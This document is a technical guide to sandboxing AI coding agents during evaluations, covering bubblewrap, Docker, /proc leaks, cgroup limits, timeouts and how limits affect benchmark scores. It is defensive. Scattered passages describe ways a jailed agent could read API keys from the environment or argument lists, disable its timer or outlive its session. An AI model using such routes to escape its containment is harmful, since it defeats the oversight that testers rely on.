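| `status` | User IDs, capabilities and memory use | Every user |
| `environ` | The variables the program started with | The same user, or a process with a special capability |
| `fd` | Links to open files and connections | As for `environ` |
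| `cwd`, `root` | Links to the working directory and root directory | As for `environ` |

If the harness passes a real token to a reporting tool as a `--token` argument, anyone logged in to the same machine can run `ps` and copy it while the tool is running. The tester should instead pass the token through standard input or a file that only the right user can read.

Some programs overwrite their arguments to hide a password, but the original text is visible until they do. A program can also overwrite its arguments to disguise itself. Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_cmdline(5)* (2026) advises readers to think of `cmdline` as the command line that the process presents to them. Because the process list may be false, the harness should log the commands it sends to the jail.

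According to Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)* (2026), `environ` contains the environment a program started with and doesn't reflect changes the program makes afterwards. If a harness reads its API key from a variable and then deletes the variable, the key may still be in `environ`. `bwrap` can expose variables in the same way, because it normally leaves a helper running as process 1 in a new process namespace, and the jailed command may be able to read the variables that helper started with.

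The kernel applies a ptrace access check, the same kind of check as for attaching a debugger, before it opens a process's `environ`. A process can always inspect itself. To inspect another process, it normally needs matching user and group IDs and at least the same capabilities, or `CAP_SYS_PTRACE`. Kerrisk, as maintainer of the Linux manual pages, documented that the link to a process's working directory requires this check too. Nakryiko added to the kernel's documentation that a process with `CAP_PERFMON`, a capability for measuring performance, can also open `environ` and the list of a process's memory areas. A builder who keeps that capability for a profiling tool could also expose keys stored in `environ`.

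A program can protect itself from others with the same user ID by turning off its "dumpable" attribute. Linux man-pages' *proc_pid(5)* explains that the program's files under `/proc` then belong to root. This helps a harness on a machine where the tester runs other software, but the harness's command line stays visible.

### A process namespace with its own /proc

The Linux man-pages demonstrate the effect of a process namespace with a shell started in new user, mount and process namespaces. After a new `/proc` is mounted, `ps ax` lists only the shell, as process 1, and `ps` itself, as process 22, even though hundreds of other processes may be running on the host.

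The namespace also prevents a command in the jail from sending signals, short messages that can interrupt or end a process, to processes outside. A signal has to be addressed to a process number, and outside processes have no number inside the jail. If a command tries to end process 4012, the host's process 4012 isn't affected. Attaching a debugger also requires a number, so the command can't use one to read the harness's memory or take control of it. The host can still see and signal every process in the jail, which the harness needs when it ends a command.

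To hide other processes with bubblewrap, the builder combines `--unshare-pid` with `--proc /proc`. In the file tree described earlier, `--proc /proc` has to come before `--remount-ro /`, because `bwrap` can't create the directory once the root is read-only. Without `--unshare-pid`, `--proc /proc` attaches the host's `/proc`, and the jail shows every host process the tester can see. Docker creates a process namespace and a matching `/proc` automatically, unless someone sets `pid: host`.

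Creating a process namespace doesn't change a `/proc` that is already mounted. Each `/proc` mount shows the processes of the namespace it was created for. If a launcher creates a new namespace but shares the host's whole file tree, the command still sees the host's process list. It can't signal those processes, since the host's process numbers don't identify them in its own namespace, but it can read their arguments. A program that looks itself up by number also finds the wrong entry. The shell in the example would look for process 1 and find the host's first process.

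The leak can expose more if the launcher creates no user namespace and the command has the same user ID as programs on the host. The command may then pass the access check for those programs, which could let it read their environment variables and follow the links to their directories and open files to reach files outside the jail's tree. A separate user namespace normally makes this check fail, but a fresh `/proc` removes the host programs' entries altogether.

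A fresh `/proc` still shows details of the whole machine, such as the processor model and total memory. Linux man-pages' *proc(5)* describes a mount option, `subset=pid`, that hides everything not related to processes. The option requires Linux 5.8 or later, and programs that set their thread count from `/proc/cpuinfo` may not run properly with it.

### Why hidepid is not a substitute

Linux can also hide processes without a namespace, through the `hidepid` option of the `/proc` mount. With the default value, 0, every user can look into every process's directory. With 1, users can see that other users' processes exist but can't open the files in those processes' directories. With 2, users no longer see those directories in `/proc`.

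`hidepid` hides processes only from other users. If the jail runs under the tester's own login, the command and the harness have the same user ID, so the command can still see the harness. Even between different users, a program can find out whether a process ID is in use by testing whether it could send a signal to it. `hidepid` also doesn't change which processes a program may signal or debug.

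The option is useful on a host shared by several testers because it hides each tester's command lines from the others. Monitoring programs may need an exception, which the administrator can grant to one group with `gid=`. The jail still needs its own process namespace.

### Running bubblewrap inside a container

Some testers put a complete coding agent in a container and let it run each command in bubblewrap. In a container without special privileges, this often fails with `Can't mount proc on /newroot/proc: Operation not permitted`.

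Docker hides some entries in the container's `/proc` by mounting over them, and makes others read-only. A new `/proc` would lack these restrictions, so the kernel doesn't allow mounting one in a nested user namespace unless an existing `/proc` is already fully visible there. In many containers, `bwrap` fails even earlier because Docker's default seccomp filter blocks it from creating the namespaces.

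For this situation, Claude Code has a setting named `enableWeakerNestedSandbox`, which makes bubblewrap attach the container's existing `/proc` instead of a new one. The file and network rules still apply, but a command can see the container's other processes, including their arguments. Anthropic warns that the setting considerably weakens security and recommends it only if the outer container already provides the isolation the user needs.

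How much this matters depends on what else runs in the container. If it contains only the agent's workspace and disposable programs, their command lines reveal little of value. If the coding agent also runs there with a key for its model, the key must not appear in any program's arguments, and the builder should check that a sandboxed command can't read the agent's `environ`.

The builder shouldn't start the container in privileged mode to make the mount succeed, because that weakens the outer jail. It is better to keep the harness outside and have it start a separate container for the agent's commands. If the agent program and its commands have to share a machine, bubblewrap can run normally in a virtual machine whose guest kernel supports user namespaces. Landlock is another option inside a container, if the container's own filter allows it. Sandlock, for example, uses Landlock rules to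 stop a command from signalling processes outside its sandbox, and its file rules can omit `/proc` from the readable directories.

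## Limiting time, memory, processes and output

A command without privileges can still use up the host's memory, run forever or print gigabytes of text. This usually happens by accident, for example because a test contains an endless loop. Limits keep such a mistake from stopping the harness and the other jails. But too tight a limit can make a capable agent fail, so the tester has to set the limits carefully and record when a command reaches one.

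### Why limits for each process are not enough

Bash's built-in `ulimit` sets limits for the shell, and every program the shell starts inherits them. Most of these limits apply to each process separately, while a cgroup limit applies to a group of processes as a whole.

Suppose a jail can run 128 processes, and `ulimit -v` allows each of them 512 MiB of memory. Together they can claim 64 GiB without any process exceeding its limit. If the jail has a cgroup limit of 512 MiB instead, all 128 processes share that amount.

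Linux man-pages' *getrlimit* (2025) describes what happens at each limit:

| Setting | What it limits | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| `ulimit -v` | Address space of one process | Requests for more memory fail |
| `ulimit -t` | Processor time of one process | The kernel sends a signal that the program can catch, and kills it at the hard limit |
| `ulimit -f` | Size of each file that a process writes | The program ends or gets the error "File too large" |
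| `ulimit -n` | Open files of one process | "Too many open files" |
| `ulimit -u` | Processes and threads of one user | "Resource temporarily unavailable" |

`ulimit -v` limits address space, which is the memory a program has reserved, whether or not it uses it. Java reserves far more than it needs, so it may fail to start even when the limit is well above the memory it would actually use. The processor-time count starts from zero for each new process, so a script that keeps starting new processes can run much longer than the limit.

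The limit set by `ulimit -u` covers all of a user's processes and threads, including those outside the jail. *The RAppArmor Package* (2013), which describes a sandbox for the R programming language, shows that a limit of 20 stops a fork bomb, but warns that the limit has to be higher than the number of processes the user already has. If the tester's login has 300 threads, setting `ulimit -u 128` prevents the harness from starting anything new. The kernel doesn't enforce this limit for root.

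These `ulimit` settings can be enough for short scripts. *GlucoAgent* (2026), a system for forecasting blood glucose, runs Python programs in bubblewrap with 512 MiB of address space, 1 MiB per written file, 64 open files and 8 seconds of CPU time. It also restricts the numerical libraries to one thread. For an agent that can run any shell command, `ulimit` is better used in addition to cgroup limits.

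### The four main cgroup limits

In cgroup v2, the current version, each cgroup is a directory under `/sys/fs/cgroup` that contains a file for each setting. The harness, or a service such as systemd, writes the limits before the command starts. These values give a jail 512 MiB of memory, no swap, 128 processes and one processor:

```
memory.max        536870912
memory.swap.max   0
pids.max          128
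cpu.max           100000 100000
```

When a cgroup reaches its memory limit, the kernel first tries to free memory, for instance by dropping cached file contents. If that doesn't help, it kills a process in the cgroup, according to *Control Group v2* in the Linux kernel documentation. The killed process can't print an error, but Bash usually prints "Killed" and returns exit status 137.

By default, the kernel may kill one process and leave the rest running. If it kills one of a test run's worker processes, the agent may see a confusing test failure. Setting `memory.oom.group` to 1 makes the kernel kill the whole group. This gives a clear result when each command has its own jail, but in a container that lasts for the whole test item, it would also end the agent's background servers and probably the container.

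Swap is disk space that the kernel uses when memory runs short. A cgroup has no swap limit by default, so a jail that reaches its memory limit can keep using more swap on the host's disk and slow down the other jails. Docker normally lets a container with a memory limit use an equal amount of swap. Setting `memswap_limit` to the same value as `mem_limit` prevents the container from using any swap.

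At the process limit, starting another process or thread fails with "Resource temporarily unavailable". Finished processes still count until a parent collects their exit status, so a container should have an init program to collect it.

The two numbers in `cpu.max` are microseconds. Here the jail may use 100,000 microseconds of processor time in every 100,000, which equals one processor. Once the jail has used its share, its commands wait for the next period and get no error. This can waste a lot of time if a program detects 24 processors and starts 24 threads. The threads can use up the share in about 4 milliseconds and then wait for the other 96 milliseconds. Setting `OMP_NUM_THREADS=1` avoids this in many numerical libraries.

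| Limit | What the command experiences | Where the harness can see it |
|---|---|---|
| `memory.max` | A process ends at once, usually with status 137 | `oom_kill` in `memory.events` |
| `memory.swap.max` | No direct error, but the memory limit takes effect sooner | `max` in `memory.swap.events` |
| `pids.max` | "Resource temporarily unavailable" | `max` in `pids.events` |
| `cpu.max` | Everything runs more slowly | `throttled_usec` in `cpu.stat` |

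Files in memory-backed directories count towards `memory.max`. The file tree described earlier allows 256 MiB in `/tmp` and 64 MiB each in `/dev/shm` and the home directory, so full directories would leave programs 128 MiB of the 512 MiB limit. Killing a process doesn't delete its files, so in a long-lived container they keep using memory until somebody removes them.

Sandlock, which uses no cgroups, limits processor time by repeatedly pausing and resuming the command's process group. Wang and Zheng consider its limits sufficient against accidental overuse by trusted code.

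### Setting a timeout

A timeout can limit wall-clock time, which is the real time elapsed, or processor time, which is the time the processor spends running the program. A command that waits forever for a reply uses almost no processor time, so it needs a wall-clock limit.

*WeightBench* (2026), which tests how well models edit neural network weights, also limits processor time to the task's wall-clock budget. A single-threaded program can't reach this limit before the budget runs out, so the limit only matters if the main timer fails. But a program with four busy threads would reach it after a quarter of the budget.

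The right time limit depends on the work. *AOrchestra* (2026), a system in which one agent directs others, allows 10 seconds for short code by default. It allows 300 seconds for tests in SWE-bench and 600 seconds for commands in Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a Linux terminal. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a microVM for agents, allows 30 minutes per command and an hour for the whole machine.

When time is up, the harness should first send SIGTERM, a signal that asks a program to finish. The program can then save data or delete temporary files, but it can also ignore the signal. A few seconds later, the harness should send SIGKILL, which no program can ignore. The standard program `timeout` does both:

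```
timeout -k 5 60 pytest
```

This sends SIGTERM after 60 seconds and SIGKILL 5 seconds later if `pytest` is still running. The exit status is 124 after an ordinary timeout and 137 if SIGKILL was needed. An out-of-memory kill also gives 137.

`timeout` should run inside the jail so that its first signal reaches the command. The agent could stop `timeout` there, so the harness also needs a slightly longer timer of its own.

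### Background programs and open pipes

Suppose the agent runs `python3 -m http.server 8000 &` to test a web page. Bash starts the server in the background and exits immediately, but the server inherits Bash's output pipe and keeps it open.

Many harnesses read output until the pipe closes. If the harness called Python's `subprocess.run` with `capture_output=True` and a timeout of 60 seconds, it would wait the full minute, try to kill Bash, which had exited successfully at the start, and report a timeout. The server would still be running.

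Bubblewrap's `bwrap` command returns when the main command ends, but by default, background programs can keep running in the jail's process namespace. With `--die-with-parent`, the kernel kills them when `bwrap` or the harness ends. In a harness with several threads, the thread that started `bwrap` has to stay alive until the command finishes, because the kernel treats that thread as the parent.

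The following function waits for `bwrap` itself to end, so an open pipe can't delay it. It also limits the output:

```python
import os
import subprocess
import time

def run(args, env, seconds, keep=20_000, ceiling=50_000_000):
    deadline = time.monotonic() + seconds
    process = subprocess.Popen(
        args, env=env, stdin=subprocess.DEVNULL,
        stdout=subprocess.PIPE, stderr=subprocess.STDOUT)
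    fd = process.stdout.fileno()
    os.set_blocking(fd, False)
    output, total, stopped = b"", 0, None
    while True:
        ended = process.poll() is not None
        try:
            chunk = os.read(fd, 65536)
        except BlockingIOError:
            chunk = b""
        total += len(chunk)
        output = (output + chunk)[-keep:]
        if ended and not chunk:
            break
        if not ended and stopped is None:
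            if time.monotonic() > deadline:
                stopped = "time"
            elif total > ceiling:
                stopped = "output"
            if stopped:
                process.kill()
        if not chunk:
            time.sleep(0.01)
    process.stdout.close()
    return process.returncode, output, total, stopped
```

`args` has to start `bwrap` with `--unshare-pid` and `--die-with-parent`, and run `timeout` inside the jail. If `timeout` allows 60 seconds plus 5, `seconds` can be 70.

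### Killing every process

The harness can clean up in three ways:

| What the harness kills | Which processes it reaches | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The process group | The command and its ordinary background programs | A program can leave the group, as many servers do when they start |
| The cgroup | Every process in the cgroup and any cgroups below it | Programs get no time to save data |
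| The first process of the process namespace | Every process in the namespace | In a long-lived container, this also ends programs that the agent still needs |

Killing the process group works for well-behaved programs and needs no special setup. The watchdog in Su and Wen's launcher kills the whole session, so it also stops ordinary background jobs, but a process that starts its own session would escape it.

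The harness kills all processes in a cgroup by writing 1 to `cgroup.kill`, which has been available since Linux 5.14. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this works even if those processes are starting new ones at the time. The harness can then check that `populated` in `cgroup.events` is 0, which means no live processes remain.

When the first process in a process namespace dies, the kernel kills all the others. This makes it easy to clean up after a command run with bubblewrap, because each command has its own namespace. If one container serves many commands, the harness can give each command its own cgroup or replace the container after a timeout.

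### Why stopping docker exec may not stop the command

When the harness runs a command through `docker exec`, the Docker daemon arranges for the command to start, so the command isn't a child of the `docker exec` client. The client only passes input and output back and forth. If the harness kills the client, the command can continue in the container, where it may use memory that later commands need or change files after the harness has reported a timeout.

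A tester can check this with a running container named `jail`:

```
timeout -s KILL 2 docker exec jail sleep 300
docker top jail
```

The first line kills the client after two seconds. If the second still lists `sleep 300`, the command has survived. The remedy is to put the timer inside the container:

```
docker exec jail timeout -k 5 60 pytest
```

If the command is still running after the harness's longer timeout, the harness should kill the container with `docker kill`.

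The first process in a container also ignores SIGTERM unless it has a handler for it. The Compose files above therefore set `init: true`, which runs a small init program as the first process to pass signals on to `tail -f /dev/null`. Without this setting, `docker stop` would normally wait 10 seconds before killing the container.

### Limiting output

The harness holds a command's output in its own memory, which the jail's cgroup doesn't limit. A program that prints the same line forever could crash the harness while staying within the jail's limits. The harness should read output continuously, keep only a fixed amount, and kill the command if its total output exceeds a set limit. If the harness stopped reading without killing the command, the pipe would fill up and the command would wait until the timeout.

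Inspect limits each output stream to 10 MB and each file read to 100 MB. `read_file()` raises an error if a file is too large, but if output is too long, Inspect drops the beginning without raising an error. UK AISI warns that this matters for structured output such as JSON, which a program can't parse if the beginning is missing. It recommends writing large results to a file and collecting them with `read_file()`. A tester can change both limits through environment variables.

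Output shown to the model needs a much smaller limit, because ten megabytes of English text is roughly 2.5 million tokens. The harness should also tell the model when output has been cut. Otherwise, the agent may conclude that an error message or file doesn't exist because it isn't in the remaining text. In one of Su and Wen's examples, the agent received the last 2,000 of a log file's 14,906 characters, and a line giving both numbers. When *FailureMem* (2026), a system for repairing software, cuts output, it also advises the agent to narrow its search. Keeping the end suits `pytest`, which prints its summary last. For a compiler, the first error is often more useful, so the harness can keep both ends.

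### Limiting disk space

`ulimit -f` limits the size of each file but not the number of files. With a limit of 1 MiB, a command can still fill 10 GiB by writing 10,240 files. Limiting the total requires a disk quota or a separate file system of fixed size for the workspace.

A microVM with its own virtual disk already limits the size of the workspace. *Tracekit Box* uses a 4 GiB workspace disk and allows at most 100,000 files, since a file system can run out of file entries while it still has free space. A memory-backed workspace also has a fixed size, but it uses up the jail's memory allowance. A workspace that bubblewrap mounts from the host has no size limit of its own. The tester should at least put all workspaces on a separate partition, so that filling it can't stop the host, and have the harness check their sizes.

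When a jail reaches its disk limit, commands fail with "No space left on device" or "Disk quota exceeded". If jails share a partition, one jail can fill it and make commands fail in another, so the harness should record the free space when a run fails.

### Automatic retries can repeat a change

Inspect's `exec()` method has a `timeout_retry` setting that is on by default. When it is on, a jail type built to handle an unreliable container service may retry a timed-out command up to twice, with a timeout of less than 60 seconds each time.

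Retrying a command after a timeout is harmless for `ls`, but suppose the agent runs a script that raises every price in a database by 10%. If the script changes half the prices before the timeout, a retry raises some of them twice. If the first attempt is still running in the container, both attempts may change the database at the same time.

UK AISI says a tool can set `timeout_retry=False` for commands whose first attempt may affect the next. A harness can't determine which of an agent's commands are safe to repeat, so a tool that lets the agent run any shell command should always use this setting. After a timeout, the agent can inspect the files and decide whether to try again.

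### Choosing the values

The tester should start by measuring what the task uses under generous limits. For a small Python project, this could mean running the reference solution ten times and letting an agent attempt the task a few times. Since Linux 5.19, the kernel has recorded the highest memory use in `memory.peak`. This is more reliable than checking memory use once a second, which can miss short peaks. The value includes cached files that the kernel could drop, so it may be higher than the task needs.

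Suppose the host has 8 processors, 16 GiB of memory and 50 GB of free disk space. The tester multiplies the highest measured values by three and rounds them up:

| Resource | Highest value measured | Times three | Limit per jail | Six jails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 160 MiB | 480 MiB | 1 GiB | 6 GiB |
| Processes and threads | 38 | 114 | 128 | 768 |
| Time for one command | 50 s | 150 s | 180 s | |
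| Workspace growth | 300 MB | 900 MB | 1 GB | 6 GB |

The programs need at most 512 MiB of memory, and the memory-backed directories may hold another 384 MiB, so the tester sets the limit to 1 GiB. Each jail also gets one processor.

If the operating system and harness need 3 GiB and one processor, there is enough memory left for 13 jails but only enough processors for seven. Running six leaves some room. The tester has to calculate this because Linux accepts limits that add up to more than the host has. Putting all the jails in a parent cgroup with a 13 GiB limit would protect the harness if somebody later started too many. The tester should then run the reference solution in all six jails at once and check that none reaches a limit.

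A tester who mainly wants to run many jails could run more than six, because agents spend much of their time waiting for the model. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much memory and processor time coding agents use. They ran Claude Code in containers without resource limits on a machine with 24 processor cores and 128 GB of memory. The 144 runs used real programming problems from the SWE-rebench collection. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the model in 33 runs and GLM-4.7-Flash in the other 111.

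On average, the agents used less than 14% of one processor core, but their memory use changed abruptly. In the most extreme run, on a medical imaging library, memory peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times the average of 264 MB. Such peaks typically lasted one or two seconds. If every agent needed 2 to 4 GB at its peak, the machine could safely run 32 to 64 of them at once, and they would use less than 36% of its processor capacity.

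These figures include about 185 MB for Claude Code itself, which the jail's limit doesn't need to cover if the harness runs outside it. The peaks still matter because they came mostly from commands, especially test runs. Peak memory ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB across tasks, so a single limit for a whole benchmark either wastes memory or stops some tasks. Agents also often repeated the same test command, and in the worst case 502 MB remained in use afterwards, so a limit that is high enough for the first run may be too low for a later one.

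Zheng and colleagues propose giving each command its own cgroup and, when a command runs out of memory, sending the agent a message that reports peak memory use and suggests reducing the work. Their prototype can also slow down less important jobs instead of killing them. In a test that replayed three recorded memory patterns with too little memory for all of them, one job died without the prototype and none died with it. The test didn't run live agents, and the prototype needs a modified kernel. A tester can adopt the separate cgroups and the messages without that kernel.

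### How limits change scores

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official ranking. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processor power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but also killed any container that exceeded it, even briefly.

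Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% without a limit. The score did not change significantly up to three times the recommended resources (p = 0.40). Beyond that, it rose by almost 4 percentage points, while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6. From strict enforcement to no limit, the score rose by 6 points (p < 0.01).

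In one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of Python packages. Under tight limits, the container ran out of memory during the installation. Other models wrote the calculation with Python's standard library, which needed much less memory. The limit therefore determined which approach could succeed. A tester who wants to measure economical use of resources should say so.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Providing five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points, in a test of 227 problems with 10 attempts at each. Anthropic repeated the main finding with several of its own models but didn't test other companies' models rigorously.

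Scores also vary when the limits stay the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A tester who compares two limits therefore needs several runs under each.

Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit at which the container is killed. The two should be close enough that scores at either level differ only by chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the guaranteed amount met this condition. Other tests may need a different factor, and testers should publish the factor they use with the score. Anthropic also advises scepticism about score differences of less than 3 points between models unless the resource settings are documented and match.

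### Recording a limit separately from a failure

Exit status 137 doesn't show whether the command ran out of memory or time. The harness should read the cgroup's counters before and after each command and save a record like this one:

```json
{
  "stopped_by": "memory",
  "exit_status": 137,
  "seconds": 41.2,
  "memory_limit_mib": 1024,
  "memory_peak_mib": 1024,
  "oom_events": 1,
  "oom_kills": 1,
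  "output_bytes": 18230,
  "output_bytes_shown": 18230,
  "agent_informed": true
}
```

The `oom` and `oom_kill` counters in `memory.events` help to show why a process was killed. If both rise, the jail probably reached its own memory limit. If only `oom_kill` rises, the kernel killed a process because memory ran out at a higher level, such as the parent cgroup or the whole host, so the agent may not be at fault.

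How the tester scores the run depends on the cause:

- **The host or the container service failed.** The tester should repeat the run and report how many runs needed this.
- **The reference solution also reaches the limit.** The limit is too low for the task. The tester should raise it and repeat the task for every model.
- **One command reached a limit and the agent could continue.** The harness should tell the agent which limit it was, and the tester can score the final result normally.
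- **The limit ended the whole run.** The tester should mark the result as "limit reached" and run the task again with a higher limit for every model. Repeating only the stopped runs would give some models an extra attempt.

Anthropic found that most tasks that crashed under strict enforcement would have failed anyway, so leaving out every run that reached a limit would inflate the score. Missing tasks also make results harder to compare. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* mentions that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure trouble. A tester should therefore publish the number of solved, failed, limited and missing tasks beside the score.

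## A complete configuration, line by line

The settings from the preceding sections combine into two complete configurations, one for bubblewrap and one for Docker Compose. Both run one test file from a workspace and use the limits worked out for the example host with six jails. Each line has a comment stating the danger that the line addresses.

### The bubblewrap version

The harness calls this script with a run number and the path of a test file that it has already checked.

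```bash
#!/bin/bash
set -eu
run=$1     # for example 0417
test=$2    # for example tests/test_parser.py

limits=(
  /usr/bin/systemd-run --user --scope  # processes that no shared limit covers
  --slice="jails-$run.slice"      # leftover jails that are hard to find
  --quiet --collect               # systemd's messages in the output
  --expand-environment=no         # host variables copied into the command
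  -p MemoryMax=1G                 # a program that fills the host's memory
  -p MemorySwapMax=0              # a program that fills the swap space
  -p TasksMax=128                 # a program that keeps copying itself
  -p CPUQuota=100%                # one jail slowing down the others
)
timer=(
  /usr/bin/timeout -s KILL 190    # a command that stops its inner timer
)
jail=(
  /usr/bin/bwrap
  --die-with-parent               # programs that outlive the timer
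  --new-session                   # text typed into the tester's terminal
  --json-status-fd 3              # a broken jail mistaken for a failed test
  --unshare-net                   # uploads and attacks on other machines
  --unshare-pid                   # signals to the harness
  --unshare-ipc                   # memory shared with host programs
  --unshare-uts --hostname jail   # the host's name
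  --unshare-cgroup                # user ID and run number in cgroup paths
  --unshare-user --disable-userns # kernel code open to namespace creators
  --uid 1000 --gid 1000           # commands that run as root
  --cap-drop ALL                  # privileges inherited from a root harness

  --clearenv                      # keys, and variables that load code
  --setenv PATH /usr/local/bin:/usr/bin:/bin       # planted programs
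  --setenv HOME /home/agent --setenv USER agent    # the tester's name
  --setenv TMPDIR /tmp --setenv TERM dumb          # colour codes in output
  --setenv LANG C.UTF-8 --setenv TZ UTC            # results that vary by host
  --setenv COLUMNS 80 --setenv PYTHONHASHSEED 0    # results that vary by run

  --ro-bind /srv/jail/python312/usr /usr   # changed programs
  --ro-bind /srv/jail/python312/etc /etc   # the host's users and servers
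  --symlink usr/bin /bin                   # scripts that can't find a shell
  --symlink usr/lib /lib                   # programs that can't find libraries
  --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64               # programs that can't start
  --proc /proc                             # the host's process list
  --dev /dev                               # the host's disks
  --size 67108864 --tmpfs /dev/shm         # unlimited shared memory
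  --remount-ro /dev                        # unlimited files in /dev
  --size 268435456 --tmpfs /tmp            # the host's temporary files
  --size 67108864 --tmpfs /home/agent      # the tester's keys
  --bind "/srv/runs/$run/workspace" /workspace  # writes anywhere else
  --remount-ro /                           # unlimited files in the root
  --chdir /workspace                       # files from the wrong directory
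  --
)
command=(
  /usr/bin/timeout -k 5 180                # an endless loop
  /usr/local/bin/pytest -q -- "$test"      # a path read as an option
)
exec "${limits[@]}" "${timer[@]}" "${jail[@]}" "${command[@]}" \
  < /dev/null 3> "/srv/runs/$run/status.json"
```

The script requests each namespace by name because `--unshare-all` creates the user and cgroup namespaces only if possible and otherwise continues without them. With the separate options, `bwrap` stops with an error if it can't create either one.

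`systemd-run --user` needs a running service manager for the harness's account. If nobody logs in to that account, an administrator can start one with `loginctl enable-linger`. On some systems, this service manager can't control processor time and `CPUQuota` has no effect but causes no error, so a test has to confirm each limit.

### The order of nesting

`systemd-run` comes first because it has to contact the host's service manager, which the jail can't reach. Everything it starts belongs to the new cgroup, including the wrappers, which use four of the 128 processes before `pytest` starts.

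The outer `timeout` runs outside the jail, where the agent can't stop it. When time runs out, it sends SIGKILL rather than SIGTERM, because SIGTERM would end `bwrap`, and `--die-with-parent` would then immediately kill everything in the jail anyway. A second `timeout` inside the jail gives `pytest` a chance to finish cleanly.

| Time | What acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 180 s | Inner `timeout` | Asks `pytest` to finish |
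| 185 s | Inner `timeout` | Kills `pytest` |
| 190 s | Outer `timeout` | Kills `bwrap`, and the whole jail ends with it |
| 195 s | Harness | Kills the outer `timeout`, with the same result |

An exit code of 1 is ambiguous here, because `bwrap` returns 1 if it can't build the jail and `pytest` returns 1 if a test fails. With `--json-status-fd`, `bwrap` also writes the command's exit code to a file, here `status.json`, which the jail can't reach. If that file contains no exit code, the command never finished in the jail.

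### Clearing the environment last

systemd's manual explains that `systemd-run --scope` passes the caller's environment on to the command. `systemd-run` itself needs `XDG_RUNTIME_DIR` to find the user's service manager, so the harness can't start it with only the nine variables meant for the agent. The harness should instead pass `XDG_RUNTIME_DIR` and nothing else. `bwrap` then removes it and sets the nine variables just before it starts the command.

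The `--expand-environment=no` line matters once the same script runs a free shell. According to the manual, `systemd-run` by default replaces text such as `${OPENAI_API_KEY}` in the command's arguments with the variable's value. In scope mode it does this itself, outside the jail. If the harness had passed on its whole environment, an agent could get the key by writing the variable's name. The option requires systemd 254 or later. Older versions don't expand variables in scope mode, so the builder can delete the line on those systems.

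### Standard input and the terminal

With `/dev/null` as standard input, a program that prompts for input gets an immediate end of file instead of waiting for the timer. The program can still open the terminal where the tester started the harness, using `/dev/tty`. Arch Linux's copy of the bubblewrap manual warns that a sandboxed program could then feed keyboard input to the terminal, and the tester's shell might run it outside the jail. `--new-session` disconnects the program from that terminal.

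As a side effect, pressing Ctrl+C stops the harness but doesn't reach the jail, so the harness has to clean up when someone interrupts it.

### If the harness crashes

`--die-with-parent` ends the jail when the process that started `bwrap` ends. Here that process is the outer `timeout`, which keeps running if the harness crashes, so the jail can continue until `timeout` expires 190 seconds after the start. It often ends sooner because a program that writes to a pipe with no reader normally receives a signal that ends it.

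Without the outer timer, `bwrap` would be the harness's child process and would end when the harness did. But then only the harness could stop a command that had disabled the inner timer, which is a worse problem than a delay of about three minutes in ending `bwrap` after a harness crash.

Systemd calls a parent cgroup a slice, and the hyphen in `jails-0417.slice` places it inside `jails.slice`. When the harness starts, it can run `systemctl --user stop jails.slice` to end every jail left over from an earlier crash. The 13 GiB limit for all jails together can also go on `jails.slice`.

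### The order of the mounts

Each directory comes before anything mounted inside it, and each `--remount-ro` comes after the mounts inside the directory it makes read-only. Adding a mount at the end of the script causes an error if its directory doesn't exist yet.

The image may also lack a file that a program needs. *Sandboxing AI agents in Linux* suggests running the program under `strace`, which records its system calls, and checking the log for files the program tries to open. The builder can do this outside the strict jail and then add the missing file to the image.

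### The Docker Compose version

```yaml
services:
  default:
    image: agent-image:1.0.0        # programs that change between runs
    pull_policy: never              # a download that replaces the image
    init: true                      # dead processes that fill the limit
    command: ["sleep", "2h"]        # a container that outlives a crash
    restart: "no"                   # a container that restarts itself
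    network_mode: none              # uploads and attacks on other machines
    read_only: true                 # changed programs
    user: "1000:1000"               # commands that run as root
    cap_drop: [ALL]                 # root's separate privileges
    security_opt:
      - no-new-privileges:true      # setuid programs
    mem_limit: 1g                   # a program that fills the host's memory
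    memswap_limit: 1g               # a program that fills the swap space
    pids_limit: 128                 # a program that keeps copying itself
    cpus: 1.0                       # one jail slowing down the others
    shm_size: 64m                   # unlimited shared memory
    tmpfs:
      - /tmp:size=256m,mode=1777    # unlimited temporary files
      - /home/agent:size=64m,uid=1000,gid=1000,mode=700  # a full disk
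    volumes:
      - workspace:/workspace        # writes to the host's own directories
    working_dir: /workspace         # files from the wrong directory
    environment:                    # results that vary by host or by run
      PATH: /usr/local/bin:/usr/bin:/bin
      HOME: /home/agent
      USER: agent
      TMPDIR: /tmp
      TERM: dumb
      LANG: C.UTF-8
      TZ: UTC
      COLUMNS: "80"
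      PYTHONHASHSEED: "0"
volumes:
  workspace: {}                     # files left over from another run
```

The image needs a `/workspace` directory that belongs to user 1000, because Docker gives a new volume the owner of the directory it covers. These commands run the test file:

```
docker compose -p run0417 up -d
tar -C project -cf - . |
  docker compose -p run0417 exec -T default tar -xf - -C /workspace
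docker compose -p run0417 exec -T default \
  timeout -k 5 180 pytest -q -- tests/test_parser.py < /dev/null
docker compose -p run0417 down --volumes --timeout 1
```

The `tar` line copies the project as user 1000. With `docker cp`, the files would normally belong to root, and the agent couldn't edit them. `-T` turns off the terminal.

The container already exists when the command starts, so the limits and the jail form one outer layer, with the timer inside it. Docker has no counterpart to `--die-with-parent`, so if the harness crashes, the container keeps running until `sleep` ends after two hours. A test item therefore has to take less than two hours. The agent could interfere with `sleep`, which runs under the same user ID, so the harness should still remove old containers when it starts. UK AISI's Inspect has the command `inspect sandbox cleanup docker` for this.

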